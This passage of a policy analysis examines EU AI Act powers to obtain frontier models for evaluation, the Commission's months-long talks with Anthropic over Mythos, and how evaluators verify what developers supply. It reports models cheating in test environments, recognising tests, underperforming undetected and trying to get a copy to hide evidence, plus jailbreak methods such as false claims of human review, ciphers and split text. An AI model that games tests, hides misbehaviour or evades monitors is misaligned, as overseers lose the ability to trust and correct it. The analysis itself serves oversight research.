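In the notice, the company gives the amount of computing to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. It has to say more about the model's abilities only if it wants to argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company with no plans to offer a model there probably doesn't have to report it.

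It is unclear whether the duty to give early notice means that the Commission can also demand early access. Requiring notice of a model that the law doesn't otherwise cover would be odd. The European Commission's warning about extra requests to companies outside the Code of Practice also covers access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which by its own definition includes the months before release. However, Article 52 only requires companies to notify the Commission, not to hand over the model. For the training period, the Commission mostly talks about "close informal cooperation", which suggests that it would rather not test the point in court.

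### A model on sale in Europe

The AI Act clearly reaches a model that Europeans can use through a chatbot or an API, but the position is less clear for older models. Article 111 gives providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to meet all their duties under the Act, and the Commission applies that deadline to such a model's whole lifecycle. Under the broad reading of "model", a company that keeps improving a model from early 2025 could therefore release a much stronger version in 2026 and claim the old model's deadline. The Commission would find that claim hard to reject on the wording of its own guidelines.

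It is also unsettled whether the Commission can order access to one of these older models before August 2027. The first ground for an evaluation, checking compliance, probably fails because the provider's duties aren't due yet. The second ground, investigating systemic risk, is more likely to succeed because Article 111 postpones the provider's duties and doesn't mention the Commission's powers. But giving access when ordered is arguably one of the postponed duties. The Commission has also told companies on its AI Act help site that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, and a provider would certainly cite that statement against an order.

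### A model for selected partners

The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a few partners can count as placing a model on the market if at least one of them uses it in the EU. If all the partners are elsewhere, whether the release counts depends on details that outsiders rarely know.

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview mainly to American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. All three have large operations in Europe. If their European staff used the model at work, the Commission could say that Anthropic had supplied it for use in the EU. If its contracts allowed use only in the United States, Anthropic could answer that it had supplied the model there and had not authorised use anywhere else.

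Anthropic might also rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thinks this would probably work. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos, probably wasn't testing of that kind. This seems too generous to Anthropic, because the partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws in software that people depend on, which looks more like ordinary use of a product than an experiment on the model. The exemption fits better when only the developer's researchers and hired testers have used the model.

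### A model used only inside the company

The main text on internal use is Recital 97 of the EU AI Act. Recitals are explanatory notes at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but they can't create duties by themselves. According to Recital 97, the duties on models don't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

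On a broad reading, the second sentence is an exception to the first, so the most capable models are covered even if the company never releases them. On a narrow reading, the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and none apply until the company places the model on the market. The articles themselves support the narrow reading. Article 2 refers to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and the definition of such a model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

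Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues for wide coverage of internally deployed models. It reasons that companies rarely use a bare model internally, and instead build it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, it argues, a provider that puts such a system into service with its own model should count as having placed the model on the market. Apollo accepts an exception for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model built to study how neural networks work, but reads it narrowly enough to exclude research aimed at the company's next product.

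This argument is good when a company uses the model in Europe but much weaker when its staff use it only in California, because Apollo's own reading requires that the system or its output be used in the EU. Apollo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal models, and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

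The Commission's guidelines count some internal use of a model as placing it on the market, namely use that is essential for providing a product or service to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that writes and checks most of the code for the chatbot it sells in Europe. The Commission could well call that use essential. The company would reply that its engineers could do the same work more slowly with an older model, and a court might have to decide how much delay would make the unreleased model essential.

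### A model withheld from the EU

If a developer blocks European users and has no European partners, the text mostly favours the developer, which has supplied nothing on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer normally counts as the model's provider when it supplies the model to a company outside the EU and that company sells a product built on it in Europe. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that built the product counts as the provider instead. The Commission could then demand access only from that company, which probably has only an API account and certainly couldn't supply the weights.

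CMS points out, however, that the Act also applies where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and finds it unclear whether this would cover a model that its developer blocks in Europe but someone uses to hack software there. But that clause is about AI systems, while Article 92 gives access to general-purpose models. The Commission could also cite the word "always" in Recital 97, but it would be asking a court to base the power on a recital.

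CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act's rules already reach foreign developers and that the gap is in enforcement, particularly once anyone can copy a model's weights across a border. This is right for open-weight models, but it doesn't help with a closed model that the developer has never offered in Europe.

An access agreement avoids these questions. UK AISI could test a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and then Mythos Preview without anyone deciding whether Anthropic had placed them on a market. The developer can share an early checkpoint, a model for internal use or one it never intends to sell. It can also share an older model and withhold the new one.

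### Five months of talks over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, UK AISI already had access to it and soon published its test results, but the European Commission had no access. By 11 May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier at a press briefing whether it had requested access to the model, he didn't answer directly.

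Members of the European Parliament were annoyed, and more so when Anthropic didn't attend a committee meeting on the subject, to which it had reportedly been invited at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee on 6 May that her office would have jurisdiction over Anthropic's activities in the EU from 2 August. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she also hoped Anthropic would follow the Code of Practice "if and when" it released Mythos to the public. Regnier promised more bluntly that once the powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed". He didn't explain how the Act would apply to a model that was not on general sale in Europe.

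In May, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. The Commission had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would use it, and the EU got access to OpenAI's cyber tools only in July, after months of requests, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. Some reports had treated the May offer as if the EU already had the model.

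Anthropic made its own offer over the weekend before 1 June, telling the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that an ENISA official said nobody had confirmed the access, and that a person close to the talks said the two sides still had to agree on how the EU would keep the model secure.

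The talks lasted another three months. Business Standard, relaying Bloomberg, describes "months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access". During that time the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still couldn't be sure of getting access to Mythos.

On 10 September, more than five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners about three months earlier. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither ENISA nor UK AISI got access to Mythos 5.1, the newest version.

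| Model | First release | UK AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | Early access | No known access |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026, to selected partners | Testing it in July | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Tested it before release | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026, to American organisations | No access in September | No access in September |

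### Did the Commission use its power?

The AI Act's powers probably didn't secure the access to Mythos. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and didn't mention a decision or a deadline. Anthropic had offered the access two months before the powers existed, and it went to ENISA, which can't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* presents the testing as one of the first uses of the new powers, which it attributes to Article 55. But Article 55 sets duties for companies, and TecnoAndroid offers no evidence that the Commission used its power under Article 92. The prospect of an order may still have made Anthropic more willing to finish the talks, but neither side has said so.

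A seat in Project Glasswing also has a different purpose from a regulator's evaluation, because partners use the model to find weaknesses in their own software. ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, had already done this with an OpenAI model. Clubic reports that they found four flaws in the code of an EU project. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking software flaws, and could have let an attacker reuse an old account-recovery link to take over an account. The developers have fixed all four.

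This work is useful, but it doesn't show the AI Office whether Anthropic assessed and reduced the risks of Mythos 5 as the Act requires. ENISA might learn things that would help the office, but nobody has said publicly whether the terms of access allow it to share them.

ENISA doesn't appear to have published any findings about Mythos 5 either. In its 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, it kept the general threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. It was still working out how much AI should change that rating, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

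### Why it took so long

The Commission had no enforcement powers until August, so it couldn't force Anthropic to do anything in April or May. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with UK AISI, which had no powers at all. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while UK AISI had a track record. The start of the Commission's powers also doesn't explain the end of the delay very well, because access came up to 39 days later and by a route that didn't depend on those powers.

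The Act may also not have covered Mythos. If Anthropic had no partners using it in the EU, the Commission would have had a weak case for an access decision even after 2 August, and Sioli's "if and when" suggests that the AI Office knew this. Doubts about the Act's coverage can explain why the Commission kept negotiating. They don't explain why Anthropic took so long to agree, because it was free to give ENISA the model in April whether or not the Act applied.

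The White House's role explains more. Schaefer reports that by 12 May it was opposing wider access to Mythos because of security concerns. It then restricted foreign access just as Anthropic and ENISA were trying to agree terms. The strongest evidence is that the British institute and the EU both lacked access to Mythos 5.1 at the same time, even though the institute had years of experience and a good relationship with Anthropic, and the EU had a law with large fines. The White House had asked Anthropic to hold new models back, which explains both cases better than anything specific to Britain or the EU.

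Even so, Washington wasn't the only cause of the delay. OpenAI is also American and was eager to help, but the EU still took about two months to get working access after the company offered it in May. Presumably it spent some of that time deciding who would use the model and how to keep it safe, and the same questions came up with Mythos. By September the arrangements were in place, and ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch. An evaluator that has secure systems and staff ready before it asks for access can save months, whatever law it works under.

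American restrictions and practical arrangements together most likely caused the delay after June. Before then, Anthropic most likely didn't regard an EU body as a priority. Outsiders can't say how many weeks each cause added without knowing the terms and dates of the American restrictions.

An access decision would not have removed the American restrictions. It would have left Anthropic worse off, because the company would have had to choose between a European fine and a dispute with its own government. EU ministers seem to have noticed the limits of acting alone. At a later meeting, several called for international cooperation on controlling AI, and the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for other regions, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

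### A possible claim to Mythos 5.1

The Commission may have a better legal claim to Mythos 5.1 than the events of September suggest. Under its guidelines, a later version from the same pre-training run counts as the same model, even if the company never releases that version in Europe. If Mythos 5.1 is an upgrade of Mythos 5, and a business in the EU has used Mythos 5, the Commission could argue that both versions are already on the EU market. It could make the same argument if either version shares its pre-training run with a Claude model that Anthropic sells to Europeans.

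Anthropic would probably answer that the guidelines define "model" too broadly, and that a version it has offered only to American organisations is not on the EU market in any ordinary sense. The Commission would first need to know which training run produced each version, and it can request that information from Anthropic under Article 91.

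## Verifying what the developer supplies

An evaluator that obtains a model, whether by agreement or by order, still has to check that it received what it asked for. It needs to know whether the model it tests is the one people will use, whether the safeguards are really off, and whether its tests drew out the model's full ability. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, the developer may have left out some of its own results, and the developer's staff may have read the test questions. How well the evaluator can check these things depends mainly on how much of the model and the company it can see.

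### How deep the access goes

In early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading closed models could mostly only send questions and read answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators needed more access. Nobody can try every possible input, so evaluators have to guess which ones will expose a fault. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the questions can correct the answers without correcting the fault.

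Casper and colleagues wanted evaluators to be able to examine a model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), to train the model further, and to see the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. A developer could let evaluators run any analysis on its own servers without letting them copy the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit. With it, auditors can easily repeat their queries, the developer risks fewer leaks, and the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Its guarantee is less convincing now, because it fails if a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

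*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, the information about it and the time allowed. It describes three levels, from basic queries with a little information to full access to the model's internals with complete internal reports. It classes reasoning traces and versions without safeguards as black-box access. As far as outsiders can tell, UK AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra was therefore still of the shallowest kind on this scale, though few evaluators had access as good in 2024.

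### The right model

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the findings may describe a version that nobody ever uses. This is the most likely problem with the model itself, and it involves no intent to deceive. Charnock and colleagues point out that a long test makes the problem worse, since a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release.

UK AISI had a mild form of this problem with Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot, but they couldn't get it for one comparison and used the released model instead. The two versions gave very similar results on related measures, but this doesn't show that they were equally good at hacking.

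Safeguards can also change after an evaluator tests them. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder. The institute therefore couldn't say whether customers were getting better safeguards than the ones that had failed.

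A developer could also switch models deliberately. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that API customers would have a hard time detecting from outputs alone that the provider was secretly serving a different model. The provider could swap the model for only some requests, or treat known test questions differently. A government evaluator would have much the same problem if a developer gave its test account a tamer model than customers get.

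*API-TAIL* (2026) sets out a check for auditors who have the model's weights. They run the genuine model on their own computers and calculate how likely it was to produce each answer the API returned. They have to allow for legitimate differences, because a provider can run the same model with different settings. Substitution is hard to detect when the provider uses a different model for only a small share of answers. If it does this for 2% of answers, an auditor who looks at 50 has a 36% chance of seeing only genuine ones.

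Under an agreement, evaluators usually have to trust the developer's description of the model they are testing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had API access to what OpenAI described as the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The European Commission, by contrast, could demand the weights and access to the servers that run the model. It could then compare hashes of the supplied weights and those on the servers. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Matching hashes would show that the weights were identical on that day, but the developer could still update the model or its filters later.

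### Safeguards off

OpenAI says it has given outside testers "models with fewer mitigations", and it gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell from either phrase exactly which protections remained.

Evaluators can start by counting refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70. Its score is 35% if every refusal counts as a failure and 65% if every refusal counts as a success. The model's true success rate could be anywhere in that range, which is too wide to be much use.

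A vague or subtly wrong answer is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks like the model doesn't know the answer. Comparing the supposedly unprotected version with the ordinary one on the same tasks can help. If the unprotected version does no better on tasks that the ordinary one refuses, either something is still blocking it or it lacks the ability. Evaluators could find out which by looking at the filters' decisions or by training the model further to remove its refusals.

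An agreement gives evaluators whatever access the developer offers. The Commission can demand the source code and weights, but even with these, evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model has a given ability. If the model remains weak after further training, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have trained it badly.

### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Even an unprotected model can score badly because the evaluator gave it too few resources. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on a cyber range in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI rightly recommends calling such a result a lower bound.

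The software around the model, often called the harness, also affects test results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness compacted the record of a long task and kept the parts the model still needed. A developer usually learns such techniques first. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best from its models, but this means they rely on the company they are testing for advice on how to test it. They should use the guidance as a starting point and also try their own methods.

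Evaluators also need enough attempts. Suppose a model fails a task every time. To find the highest true success rate, *p*, that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set the chance of that many failures in a row at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

- After 10 attempts: *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = about 26%
- After 100 attempts: *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = about 3%

These are 95% upper bounds, so ten failures can't rule out that the model succeeds a quarter of the time. Even the 3% bound isn't very reassuring if attempts are easy to repeat, because an attacker needs only one success. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker has the same tools and budget as the evaluator. A thousand attempts with a poor harness would give a precise estimate of the success rate with that harness, which could be lower than the rate a better-equipped attacker would achieve.

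One hundred attempts at 100 million tokens each take 10 billion tokens, as much as the whole 200-task evaluation in the earlier example. If each attempt lasted 42.6 hours, which was GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, an evaluator with six days would need to run about 30 copies of the network at once.

Developers have often given evaluators less than a week to evaluate a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The Commission can specify both the time and the computing capacity in an access decision, while British and American evaluators have to negotiate them.

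More attempts can also produce scores that are too high, because models sometimes cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and legal powers would not have solved this problem.

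### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. This ability may have affected UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which detected signs of a simulation.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which records came from tests. Because some wordings of the question suit one model and not another, they chose up to five wordings for each model. A model's score is an estimate of how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored 76%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 89%.

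In each of the three closed model families, the newest model was best at recognising tests. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current ones are probably better. But Li and colleagues measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model might have this ability without ever acting on it.

Souly and colleagues tried to build tests that models wouldn't recognise as tests. They copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared their simulations with records of UK AISI staff using the actual product. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

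The models did better when the simulation gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Part of the problem is that real users rarely set up such situations, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test, however realistic the tools are. When reasoning before answering, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found no sabotage, but they accept that a model might attempt it only when confident that it would not be caught.

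Reasoning traces help with this check. Anthropic gave Souly and colleagues its models' full reasoning, but they had none for OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research had GPT-5.5's reasoning when it tested whether the model would deliberately score badly if high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of test awareness in 52% of those samples, and in none from a control version. Without the traces, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers. Apollo later found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

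Anthropic says Mythos 5 doesn't always write down what it has noticed, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform without being detected. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall, but the results show that clean reasoning traces are weak evidence.

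Evaluators can learn more if they have access to the model's internal states. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations. The model may behave worse with real users than in tests, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting, in which case the suppression itself causes the misbehaviour and real users would not see it.

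The Commission could order the access needed to repeat this experiment, but other evaluators need the developer's permission. METR warns that if future models misbehave less, an ordinary pre-release evaluation won't show whether they have improved or learned to evade the monitors. It thinks evaluators could tell only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

Even deep access may not be enough with current methods. UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance, but acknowledges that it still can't rule out that awareness of the test changed how Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 behaved. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight methods could get worse.

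### The developer's own results

Evaluators can't repeat every test that a developer has run, so they need a way to judge the developer's account of those tests. In 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own measurements weren't misleading. METR redacted the checklist's exact wording from the published evaluation, so the public can't judge how probing it was. Sato, who answered readers' questions about that evaluation, said the redactions didn't affect the conclusions.

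OpenAI also told METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues put this sort of yes-or-no statement at the bottom of their scale for disclosing test results. Full reports and transcripts, which they put at the top, would let an evaluator see whether the company had designed its tests badly or stopped them too soon.

A developer may also control what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The AI Office should consider this control when it reads such reports, since the European Commission wants evaluators to be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

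Without access to a model, an evaluator can't check the developer's figures for it. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI couldn't verify this improvement before the release because Anthropic hadn't given it the new model.

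The European Commission can demand full test reports under Article 91. If it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, its regulation also requires the provider's written defence to be "correct, complete and not misleading".

### Penalties and detection

Supporters of a statutory power can argue that penalties make answers more reliable. Misleading a voluntary evaluator puts a company's reputation at risk, and perhaps a useful relationship, but a company that misleads the Commission also risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. It therefore has good reason to check its answers, keep the records behind them and correct its mistakes. An employee who objects to a misleading answer will also find it easier to persuade a manager if the company could be fined.

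The objection is that an evaluator can't punish a gap it can't detect. A company with a turnover of €40 billion, for example, faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it puts its chance of getting caught at 1%, the expected fine is at most €12 million. At 25%, it is at most €300 million. If an honest answer would delay a product and cost the company €100 million, the fine deters it only in the second case. Managers don't usually calculate this coldly, but a fine they don't expect to pay won't change their behaviour much.

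*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends the objection, arguing that mandatory evaluation is "necessary but not sufficient" if a model can conceal its abilities from evaluators. The threat of fines doesn't help much here, because the company may be as mistaken about the model's abilities as the evaluator.

The objection is correct about gaps that nobody ever discovers, but evaluators don't have to find every gap themselves. A former employee might reveal one, or another government's tests might contradict the company's. Journalists had already told the AI Office's staff about some of the escaped agents. A company that gives a false answer has to worry for years about being exposed in any of these ways.

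Evaluators can also raise the odds of catching false results with spot checks. If a company has misreported 5 of 100 results and an evaluator reruns 20 chosen at random, it has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the false ones. It then has to tell a false result from ordinary variation between runs, which is easier when the reported result is far from the true one. Spot checks won't reveal tests that the company left out of its report. The evaluator would need the company's records of what it ran to find those, and a legal power to demand documents makes the records easier to get.

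Penalties may also discourage disclosure. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A company might share less if its lawyers expected each incident to be used in a case against it.

### Keeping the questions private

Evaluators can check whether a developer has trained a model on their test questions by writing new ones of similar difficulty and comparing the scores. If the model does much better on the old questions, they have probably leaked. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

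OpenAI offers testers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it doesn't store their questions or the model's answers. Testers have to trust the company to do this. Running the model on a government's own computers is much safer, and the American agreements allow testing in classified environments. The Commission could get similar protection by obtaining the weights, or some protection by ordering the provider to turn off its logging.

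OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run it with tools. As with logging, a government tester may have to choose between keeping its questions private and keeping monitoring that is useful for detecting such behaviour.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, might eventually let a developer and an evaluator run a test together without showing each other the weights or the questions. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before they can be widely relied on. Until then, evaluators will have to keep replacing their questions, which is a lot of work when a single good test takes months to build.

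### The checks compared

| Check | Best evidence | Usual position under an agreement | What EU law allows | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model | Matching weights on the live servers | API access and the developer's label | Weights and access to servers | Later changes |
| Safeguards off | Refusal counts, filter decisions, further training | Reduced safeguards if the developer agrees | Source code, weights, no constraints that impede testing | Telling inability from leftover training |
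| Strong elicitation | Results at several budgets, with many attempts | Negotiated time, sometimes only days | Set time and computing capacity | No proof of a ceiling |
| Test awareness | Realistic tests, reasoning traces, changes to internal states | Reasoning traces from some developers | Inspecting and changing internal states | Awareness that current methods miss |
| Complete results | Full reports, raw records, spot checks | Selected results and statements | Documents and answers, with fines | Gaps that nobody detects |
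| Private questions | Running the model on the evaluator's computers | Promises not to store data, some classified testing | Weights, or logging turned off | Cost of replacing questions, loss of safety alarms |

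## Acting on what an evaluation finds

If UK AISI finds that an unreleased model can help someone hack a power station, it can tell the developer and brief ministers, and it can publish the finding if its terms of access allow. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order the developer to fix the model or delay the release. The European Commission can order changes to a model or take it off the EU market, but only under certain conditions.

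### The fixes of 2025

The best public evidence that developers act on evaluators' findings comes from two accounts published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describe the companies' work with the two government bodies.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, helped CAISI understand how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released product and found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted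 text gives the agent new instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

From May 2025, UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the company's safety monitor. The institute met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week, and the company strengthened the safeguards between rounds of attack. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train its classifiers further. One group of flaws had let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering any moderation.

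OpenAI reports that, by the end, UK AISI considered the full system much stronger. The institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

The two government bodies also attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4. They found that an attacker could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

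These accounts are good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because the companies chose the examples. OpenAI gives a repair time only for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic gives none, and neither company says how many reported weaknesses it left unfixed. UK AISI welcomed both accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* but didn't add a list of its own.

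### Releasing a model with a concern outstanding

No public document records a developer releasing a model after a government evaluator advised against it. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the model's launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. The institute often needed only hours to develop them, and they didn't appear to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, and OpenAI published that warning alongside the model.

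OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and the classifiers' verdicts in real time, so an outsider would probably need much longer to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had also run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best attack from that search succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after further fixes. OpenAI also thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so a rule against releasing a model while testers expect to find another would stop nearly every release.

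Still, UK AISI had told OpenAI that the problem was likely to recur, and OpenAI alone decided whether to launch. If the institute had thought the risk too high, it could have told OpenAI and ministers, but it had no power to delay the launch.

Evaluators may have objected to a release even though no objection is on record, because they usually report to the company in private and the company writes much of what the public later reads. They may also never say whether a model should be released, because their job is to measure risks and no agreement is known to set a level of risk at which a developer must wait. The record therefore doesn't show whether a developer would obey an objection.

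Publishing a finding can put some pressure on a developer, but an evaluator that depends on goodwill can lose its access at any time, so it has to consider how the developer will react to an embarrassing report. eWeek points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI only weeks after the institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, though the White House's request better explains that decision.

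### Fable 5 and the export controls

A government can act on a finding even if its evaluator can't. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models after a finding that came from Amazon rather than CAISI.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and others tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

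Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. Its letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

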